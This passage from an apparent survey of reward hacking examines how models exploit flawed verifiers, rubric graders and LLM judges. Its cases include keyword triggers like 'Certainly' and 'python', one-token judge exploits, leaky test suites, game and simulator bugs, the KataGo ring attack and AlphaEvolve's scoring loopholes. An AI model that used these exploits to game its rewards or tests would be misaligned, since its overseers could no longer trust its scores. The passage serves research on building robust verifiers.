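Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward, however the developer builds the proxy:

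gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. With 300,000 comparisons, the largest number tested, any divergence beyond about 13 nats adds risk without raising the limit. The proof assumes that gold rewards follow a bell curve. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

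### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

The decline can also be sudden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

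One of the four was a version of the highway-merging problem that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their car on the ramp. This raised the average speed but lengthened commute times, and a trial with only small networks would not have revealed this behavior.

The kind of fault in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one did harm. The other five measured something different from the true goal, or measured it in only part of the simulation, and four of them did harm. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so the results don't show how common such failures are in practice.

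Some Riverraid agents also found a flaw that nobody had planted. Their proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. A bug in the simulator could hold the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, which earned a high proxy reward.

These results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who saw little effect from the size of the optimized model. But they compared only two sizes, and perhaps neither was large enough to make a new strategy possible.

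### A weak grader and a strong one

Many developers now have an AI model grade answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, which took no part in the training, provided reference grades.

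Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had started to credit since the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits all three panel members rejected, using the rubric's weights.

| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
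| Weak, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained against the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained against the strong grader was still improving at its last test, when it scored 0.316. The weak grader's scores did not reflect the first model's decline, since they were highest at or very near the end of training.

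The graders sometimes gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have learned to trigger the same kinds of mistakes more often, without finding new ones. The share of wrong medical credits rose by about as much when the trained model had 14 or 32 billion parameters as when it had 7 billion.

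A better grader didn't solve every problem. Gupta and Joshi found that on 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is a specification gap, because the grader mostly applied the rubric correctly but the rubric left out qualities that mattered.

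The study has one main run for each grader and subject, and its panel can be wrong too. The two graders differ in other ways besides their error rates, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the decline.

### Why RLVR amplifies whatever the verifier accepts

A widely used RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question by giving each one an advantage:

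advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula does not depend on whether an accepted answer is right.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts one. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. If the model wrote 32 answers and the verifier accepted one, that answer would get about 5.6. Rare successes are therefore reinforced most strongly, which helps a model learn hard tasks, but a false accept is reinforced just as strongly when it is the only accepted answer.

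If a group contains both right answers and false accepts, both get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour either. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if all eight are wrong. False accepts could take over, hold steady or stop learning, depending on which of these situations is most common, and experiments have produced all three outcomes.

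### Planted false accepts

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can check exactly. They started with a perfect verifier and introduced one kind of error at a time. They trained the models for 500 steps, then tested them on new problems. The table shows their average accuracy.

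| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

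The two keywords had very different effects because they led to different behaviour. To earn the "Certainly" reward, the model put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. The verifier soon accepted nearly everything, so accuracy stopped improving, but the model kept its arithmetic skills. To earn the "python" reward, the model wrote what looked like a computer program and then made up its output. Training reinforced this in place of working through the sum, and accuracy collapsed.

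Egashira and colleagues measured the difference using "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to all answers containing a trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers.

They then trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-word triggers, each in a separate run. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, and common triggers with a negative one led to collapse. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did no harm. For example, two triggers had similar conditional advantages (−0.13 and −0.14). The first appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial answers, and its run ended with an average true reward of 0.02. The second appeared in 5.9%, and its run ended at 0.89.

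Reducing the verifier's error rate did not always improve training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong values that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range may have led the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

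Gupta and Joshi also made the triggers unreliable. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. They attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward, so at the start of training it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that right answers always received the reward, so once the model could get more than half the sums right, solving them earned more reward on average than using the trigger.

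A trigger also has no effect if the model never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word did it no harm. Another planted flaw accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most models had difficulty hitting the range reliably, and the flaw usually only delayed training.

The main results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they all come from one arithmetic task, and real verifiers can have several interacting flaws.

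### Model-based and rule-based verifiers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw they found by accident, similar to a keyword that earns full marks. They were training a model with another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge saw the question, the model's answer and a correct reference answer. In one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that a single phrase came to make up 94.26% of the outputs.

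Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, including punctuation marks and introductory phrases. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, Llama 3 70B 66.2%, GPT-4o 10.4%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger judges were not always more reliable, since a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0%. These judges are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones.

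Chance can determine whether training finds such a flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers ran the same training ten times on mathematics problems graded by an AI judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer who had trained only one model could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

Rule-based verifiers, which compare answers using fixed rules, tend to err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared them with model-based verifiers on mathematics problems. The rule-based verifiers often failed to recognize right answers in an unexpected format, especially when the model being trained was stronger. Model-based verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. Gupta and Joshi report that in a run with a judge given extra training for the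 task, the reward diverged from true performance at around step 450.

Simple patterns fooled generative model-based verifiers, which write out their verdict, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative model-based verifiers, which only output a score, were much more robust, both on fixed answers and in training.

The better choice of verifier also depends on the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most for answers that are hard to check, such as complex mathematical expressions. Rules may be enough for simple numerical answers. A verifier that is harder to exploit can still be the worse choice if it rejects so many correct answers that the model has too few to learn from.

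### Leaky tests that did little harm

Test suites are an important case because developers use them widely in training and they are known to accept wrong programs. Zhang (2026) used the MBPP programming tasks to test how such errors affect training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Each task comes with about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more.

Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same settings and random seeds. Zhang rewarded one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps in each group. Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data.

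Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests than under the additional tests. But on tasks outside the training set, the models trained on the additional tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups improved on the starting model. False accepts made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear increase.

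Zhang examined all 2,821 false accepts from the main model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the rest failed the additional tests for other reasons, such as mistakes in those tests or inputs that the task did not allow. The estimated share of wrong programs started at 68.8% and fell as the review found more of these problems. The confirmed share was 45.4% for a DeepSeek model and 62.8% for a Llama model.

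Four hundred steps might have been too few for the models to learn to exploit the tests, so Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, three times with each set of tests. False accepts still didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the experiment would probably have detected a rise of about three and a half points over the whole run. The Llama result is weaker, since the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

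Training had many opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In about one in eight of the groups where at least one program passed, all the passing programs were false accepts, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. Yet the models seem to have kept making their old mistakes, since they were producing most of the same wrong outputs before any training. On the task with the largest persistent flaw, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate tricks.

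These results fit the theory for pass/fail rewards, which predicts that false accepts keep the same share of accepted programs. They also suggest why Egashira and colleagues saw such different behaviour. In their experiment, one keyword worked on every sum, so each success reinforced a habit that also worked on the next problem. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task usually helps only with that task, so there may have been no general trick to learn.

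The false accepts were also predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false accepts during training. On tasks where the audit found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others.

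The averages may obscure some harm. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the main model did 1.60 points worse when trained on the original tests. But the difference went the other way for the DeepSeek model, and a few tasks accounted for most of it. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model might find tricks that these could not. The longer runs also reused the same training tasks.

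### Fuzzing verifiers before training

Zhang's audit relied on a model's ordinary output, so it could miss flaws that the model reaches only after training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for such flaws by fuzzing verifiers with deliberately difficult answers. Ray wrote three small verifiers with planted bugs, one each for arithmetic answers, requests to software tools and short programs, and a stricter version of each. An answer that the buggy version accepted and the strict one rejected counted as a possible exploit.

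The buggy verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool requests and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray then used two simple optimizers that chose answers from a fixed set of templates and favoured those that earned rewards. On arithmetic, one of them reached an average reward of 0.967 with the buggy verifier, but only 15.4% of its answers passed the strict one. When the same optimizer trained on the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.762 and 76.2% of its answers passed.

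In a separate test, a search through the templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-request trials. This is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would find one, because Ray did not train a language model, the tasks were toy problems, and the template collection already contained answers that exploited the planted bugs. The false-accept rates were measured on answers designed to break the verifiers, so they could be far higher than the rates in ordinary use.

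Ray also tried some of the cases on existing software, with less dramatic results. The widely used mathematics verifier math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, which some developers might accept. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool requests, but only because it could not read any of them. A verifier can therefore get a perfect score on a fuzzing test because the test never reached the part that matters.

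### Exploitability and error rate

Experiments by Egashira and colleagues directly support the conclusion in Gupta and Joshi's survey that exploitability matters more than error rate. Qwen lost about three percentage points of accuracy when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but lost almost all of its accuracy when the verifier reliably accepted a single word.

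In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a program can check all 124,416 combinations to find exactly which features determined a decision. The true reward depends on citing those features and no others. Before training, the researchers measured each flawed verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations.

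One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Its selection error was 20.8%. It did not penalize extra features, so the model padded its explanations, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while its score from the verifier was 0.940. Another verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Its selection error was 50.4%, no better than chance, but training against it did less harm. The model quickly got full marks on nearly every answer, so it learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score ended at 0.714. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

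Selection error still helped predict the type of outcome when combined with the direction of the mistakes and a short pilot run, including for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The combination did not reliably predict the amount of damage.

Error rates also matter. The weak and strong rubric graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the one that made more mistakes led to a worse model. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If two verifiers have similar flaws, the more accurate one is probably safer.

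The definition of "exploitable" is also a problem. Gupta and Joshi treat the leaky MBPP tests as not exploitable by the model. But Zhang's models wrote wrong programs that passed these tests from the start and earned rewards for them throughout training, so the flaws should count as exploitable by Gupta and Joshi's own definition. It also seems to matter whether one trick works across many tasks and whether it earns more reward than solving them properly. If researchers wait until they see the damage to call a flaw exploitable, the claim that exploitable flaws cause damage becomes true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by measuring properties such as trigger frequency, conditional advantage and selection error before training.

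Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, so the evidence could make verifier errors look less harmful than they are. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

Some Qwen models may also have seen the benchmark questions before. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a popular test set, it completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study, training the same Qwen model with random rewards raised its score on that test set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but a rising score on such a test is weak evidence that the verifier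 was good.

The contrast between harmless and harmful errors also appears in models other than Qwen. Egashira and colleagues found it with OLMo, Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same types of outcome with Phi, and Zhang's longest runs used DeepSeek and Llama models. But the chance of finding a given exploit may vary between model families. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a small amount of cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

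Most of the studies in the survey used mathematics problems, and few of them trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers that grade the long, multi-step work of AI agents.

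## Case reports from games, simulators and evolved programs

Researchers planted many of the flaws in those experiments, or chose graders they knew were weak. Optimizers have also found flaws that nobody planted, in games, simulators and scoring programs that worked well enough for their usual purposes. The early cases go back to the 1990s, and people found most of them by accident.

### Flaws that people knew about or could easily see

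In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a place where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. The problem was obvious to anyone watching. This was a specification gap rather than a coding error, because the points measured racing reasonably well only when players were trying to win.

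In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. In each round, the algorithm tried 798 random variations of a network and moved the network toward the 50 that scored best. One of the resulting agents stopped trying to clear the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating this.

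*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. It describes the Q\*bert trick as a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent does lose the life. If so, the trick may be a loophole in the rules rather than a coding error. Another account concerns NERO, a 2005 video game in which robots evolve as people play. During development, players put up walls so the robots would learn to walk around them, but the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and carried them over the walls.

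### Flaws that nobody had reported

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second, new trick in Q\*bert. After clearing the first level, the agent hopped around seemingly at random, and the game didn't move on to the next level. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000 for an AI system. The researchers noticed this while watching the trained agents play, but they couldn't explain it. According to Lehman and colleagues, even after decades of play, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug.

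The optimizer didn't reach this bug easily. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. In the main comparison, only one run in three ended with an average score high enough to suggest that it had found the bug, and no run had a score that high at the two-hour point. Even the successful network got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The software adjusts the pressure on a cable that catches the plane's hook, and the score favoured low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. The algorithm had no apparent bugs, so he checked the simulator. Very large forces exceeded the largest number the program could store, and the stored value sometimes rolled over to zero. A landing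 violent enough to wreck the plane could therefore get a perfect score. An engineer trying to stop the plane gently would have had no reason to test such a force.

A model that experts have checked carefully can also fail this way. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-vetted model of the forces between atoms. An evolutionary search found a very low-energy arrangement with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out. The next search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

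GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, exposed similar gaps in test suites. It scores each program by the number of tests the program passes. In one project, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and they accepted a GenProg program that always returned an empty list. In another, an evolved program deleted the files containing the expected answers, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program in the population. The people who wrote these tests had in mind human programmers, who seldom do such things, although AI coding agents sometimes game their tests in similar ways.

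OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is a later example in a physics simulator. One team of agents earned reward for staying out of sight and the other for finding them, in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers also learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Some hiders exploited the simulation of contact between objects to push ramps out of the arena. These tricks were visible in recordings of the games. OpenAI had built the arena for the experiment, so ordinary users had had little chance to find the flaws first.

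### An adversary for KataGo

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go, in which two players place stones and try to surround territory. It plays far better than any person, and many amateurs and professionals have used it since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games. An analyst who uses KataGo to check whether a move is good is treating it as a validator.

The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a version that had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

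Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn little from the results. They therefore first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Later they gradually increased KataGo's search.

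The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training. It led KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the protected version and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of what KataGo had used. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version playing with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million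 visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges the ring. For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Someone using KataGo to analyse the game would get the same wrong estimate.

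As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Strong players have little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs. KataGo's own training also missed the weakness, although it used about seven times as much computing as the attack. In self-play, both sides share the same misjudgement, so neither is likely to set out to build and capture such a ring. The attack's much smaller search succeeded because it had a different opponent and a different goal.

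People could exploit the flaw without a computer once they knew what to look for. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

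### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. It used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

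In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

| Version of the Go program | Search per move (visits) | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
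|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Every adversary in the table used some form of the ring attack. The variations look minor to a person and are no harder to defend against, but training against one form gave KataGo little protection from the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

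The vision transformer's results suggest that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a likely explanation.

The defences did make attacks take more computing. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already met. An adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits after about 1,400 GPU-days. Training against known attacks also took little computing, and finding them took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and that finding attacks with less computing would help to build that collection.

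### AlphaEvolve's numerical scorers

More recent optimizers use a language model to write and rewrite programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a person supplies scoring code for a problem. The language model edits the better programs found so far, the scoring code tests the new versions, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

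The system usually evolves programs that search for answers instead of writing the answers itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best answer it can, and may try millions of candidates. A few thousand requests to the language model can therefore lead the scoring code to evaluate billions of candidates, so counting only the requests would greatly understate the optimization pressure on the scoring code.

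Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, a member of the team, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits in the code. Mathematicians had used numerical approximations like those in the scoring code for years, but mostly on functions and shapes they had chosen in good faith.

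The first problem the team tried involved the integral of a function, the area under its curve. The scoring code estimated the area numerically, which works well for reasonably smooth functions. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that threw off the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Karl Sims found a similar flaw in the 1990s, when simulated swimming creatures gained speed from errors in a simple integration method. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a series of equal intervals. This approach worked on several related problems.

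Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections. The exact answer is known and forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving a point on or above the curve. The scoring code joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area being better. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area was smaller than the area under the true curve.

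The team noticed because they knew the right answer. They repaired the scoring using the facts that the curve never falls and that its slope never exceeds 3. From each point, the new code drew a flat line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and counted the area below all of these lines. This area always includes everything under the true curve, so no choice of points can score better than the true minimum. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

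The team also tightened the scoring for a problem about polygons, in which every corner must be the same distance from four others. The first version accepted approximately equal distances, and AlphaEvolve exploited this with degenerate shapes. The later version divided each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding corners together no longer helped. For a problem about touching cylinders, the team required all the contacts to be inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

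Scoring that can err only on the cautious side can underrate good solutions. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that fits around the corners of a corridor. For a three-dimensional version, *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reports a certified volume of at least 1.81. Its scoring counts a point of the object only if the point clears the walls throughout every small step of the motion, so longer steps exclude more of the object. At one resolution, using finer steps adds about 0.05 to the certified volume, and halving the grid size adds about 0.02. The paper also describes a bug that gives a score of zero to any motion containing a step with no rotation. The bug rejects valid solutions, so an optimizer gains nothing by triggering it, and it did not affect the published result.

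More precise arithmetic doesn't help when the score measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for a formula that measures how complicated a geometric shape is and that improves with each step of a simplifying process. It reports that in the first few runs, the formulas exploited information that revealed how many steps had already taken place. A formula that just counts steps improves every time without measuring the shape.

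### Weaknesses in evolved systems code

Engineers have begun using the same approach on the software that runs data centres, where a program's score depends on a fixed set of test workloads. Two such systems, AdaEvolve and Engram, produced programs that scored 12% to 60% higher than human-designed ones, according to the systems' developers. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the evolved program was worse than the one it replaced.

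Their tool, AIChilles, uses differential testing to compare the two programs on the same workload. It treats four outcomes as weaknesses: the evolved program fails where the original works, takes much longer, uses much more memory, or gives a worse solution. To find such workloads, it does the following:

1. It extracts the settings of a workload from the scoring code, such as the number of processors, and an AI agent works out which combinations are valid.
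2. It assigns a separate agent to each of the four types of weakness, because a single agent that looked for all of them was less effective.
3. It tracks how often each part of the program runs, which steers the search away from finding the same fault repeatedly.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 evolved programs, covering five tasks, three evolution systems and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). They found 49 distinct weaknesses.

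| Type of weakness | Number found |
|---|---|
| Much longer running time | 25 |
| Much higher memory use | 11 |
| Failure where the original program works | 7 |
| Worse solution | 6 |

One of the tasks was to decide which processor should hold each of many AI models. The 45-line human-designed program makes a single pass through the models. A 66-line version evolved by a system called OpenEvolve scored higher on the test workloads, but it compares every pair of processors each time it places a model. Doubling the number of processors doubles the original program's running time and quadruples the evolved one's. Engram's 456-line version repeatedly tries to improve its placements, which also takes much longer on large systems. A slow program may still be computing placements after demand has changed.

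These results are closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory than to the Q\*bert bug. For this task, the score measured how well the program balanced the load but not how long it took, so evolution could trade speed for a better score. The evolved programs were usually better on the workloads that were scored. The scoring had a specification gap, which AIChilles found by testing workloads and properties that the score left out.

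Telling the language model to avoid risky programs didn't prevent the weaknesses. When Zhou and colleagues added AIChilles to the evolution process and penalized programs with weaknesses, the final programs did not have them. But scores improved less, and in some cases the best program was close to the human-designed one. Some of the reported gains had therefore come from making programs less robust.

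The counts come from a search for bad workloads, so they don't show how often an evolved program would do worse than the original in a real data centre. AIChilles also didn't look for or count workloads on which the original program did worse.

### The limits of case reports

Each case proves that a flaw existed and that a particular optimizer could reach it. The cases don't show how often this happens, because researchers rarely publish searches that found no exploit. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Those stories could have come from a few hundred experiments or hundreds of thousands.

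Many exploits also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final, successful experiment. They think a mismatch between the score and the goal is probably the most common way that evolution surprises the people who use it. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, not a measurement, and the published cases could make exploits look more or less common than they are.

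Published cases also tend to be the obvious ones. Feldt's landings were implausibly good, the Q\*bert score was about forty times the previous best, and AlphaEvolve beat a minimum that mathematicians had proved. An exploit that raised a score by 5% would be much easier to miss, especially when nobody knows the best possible score.

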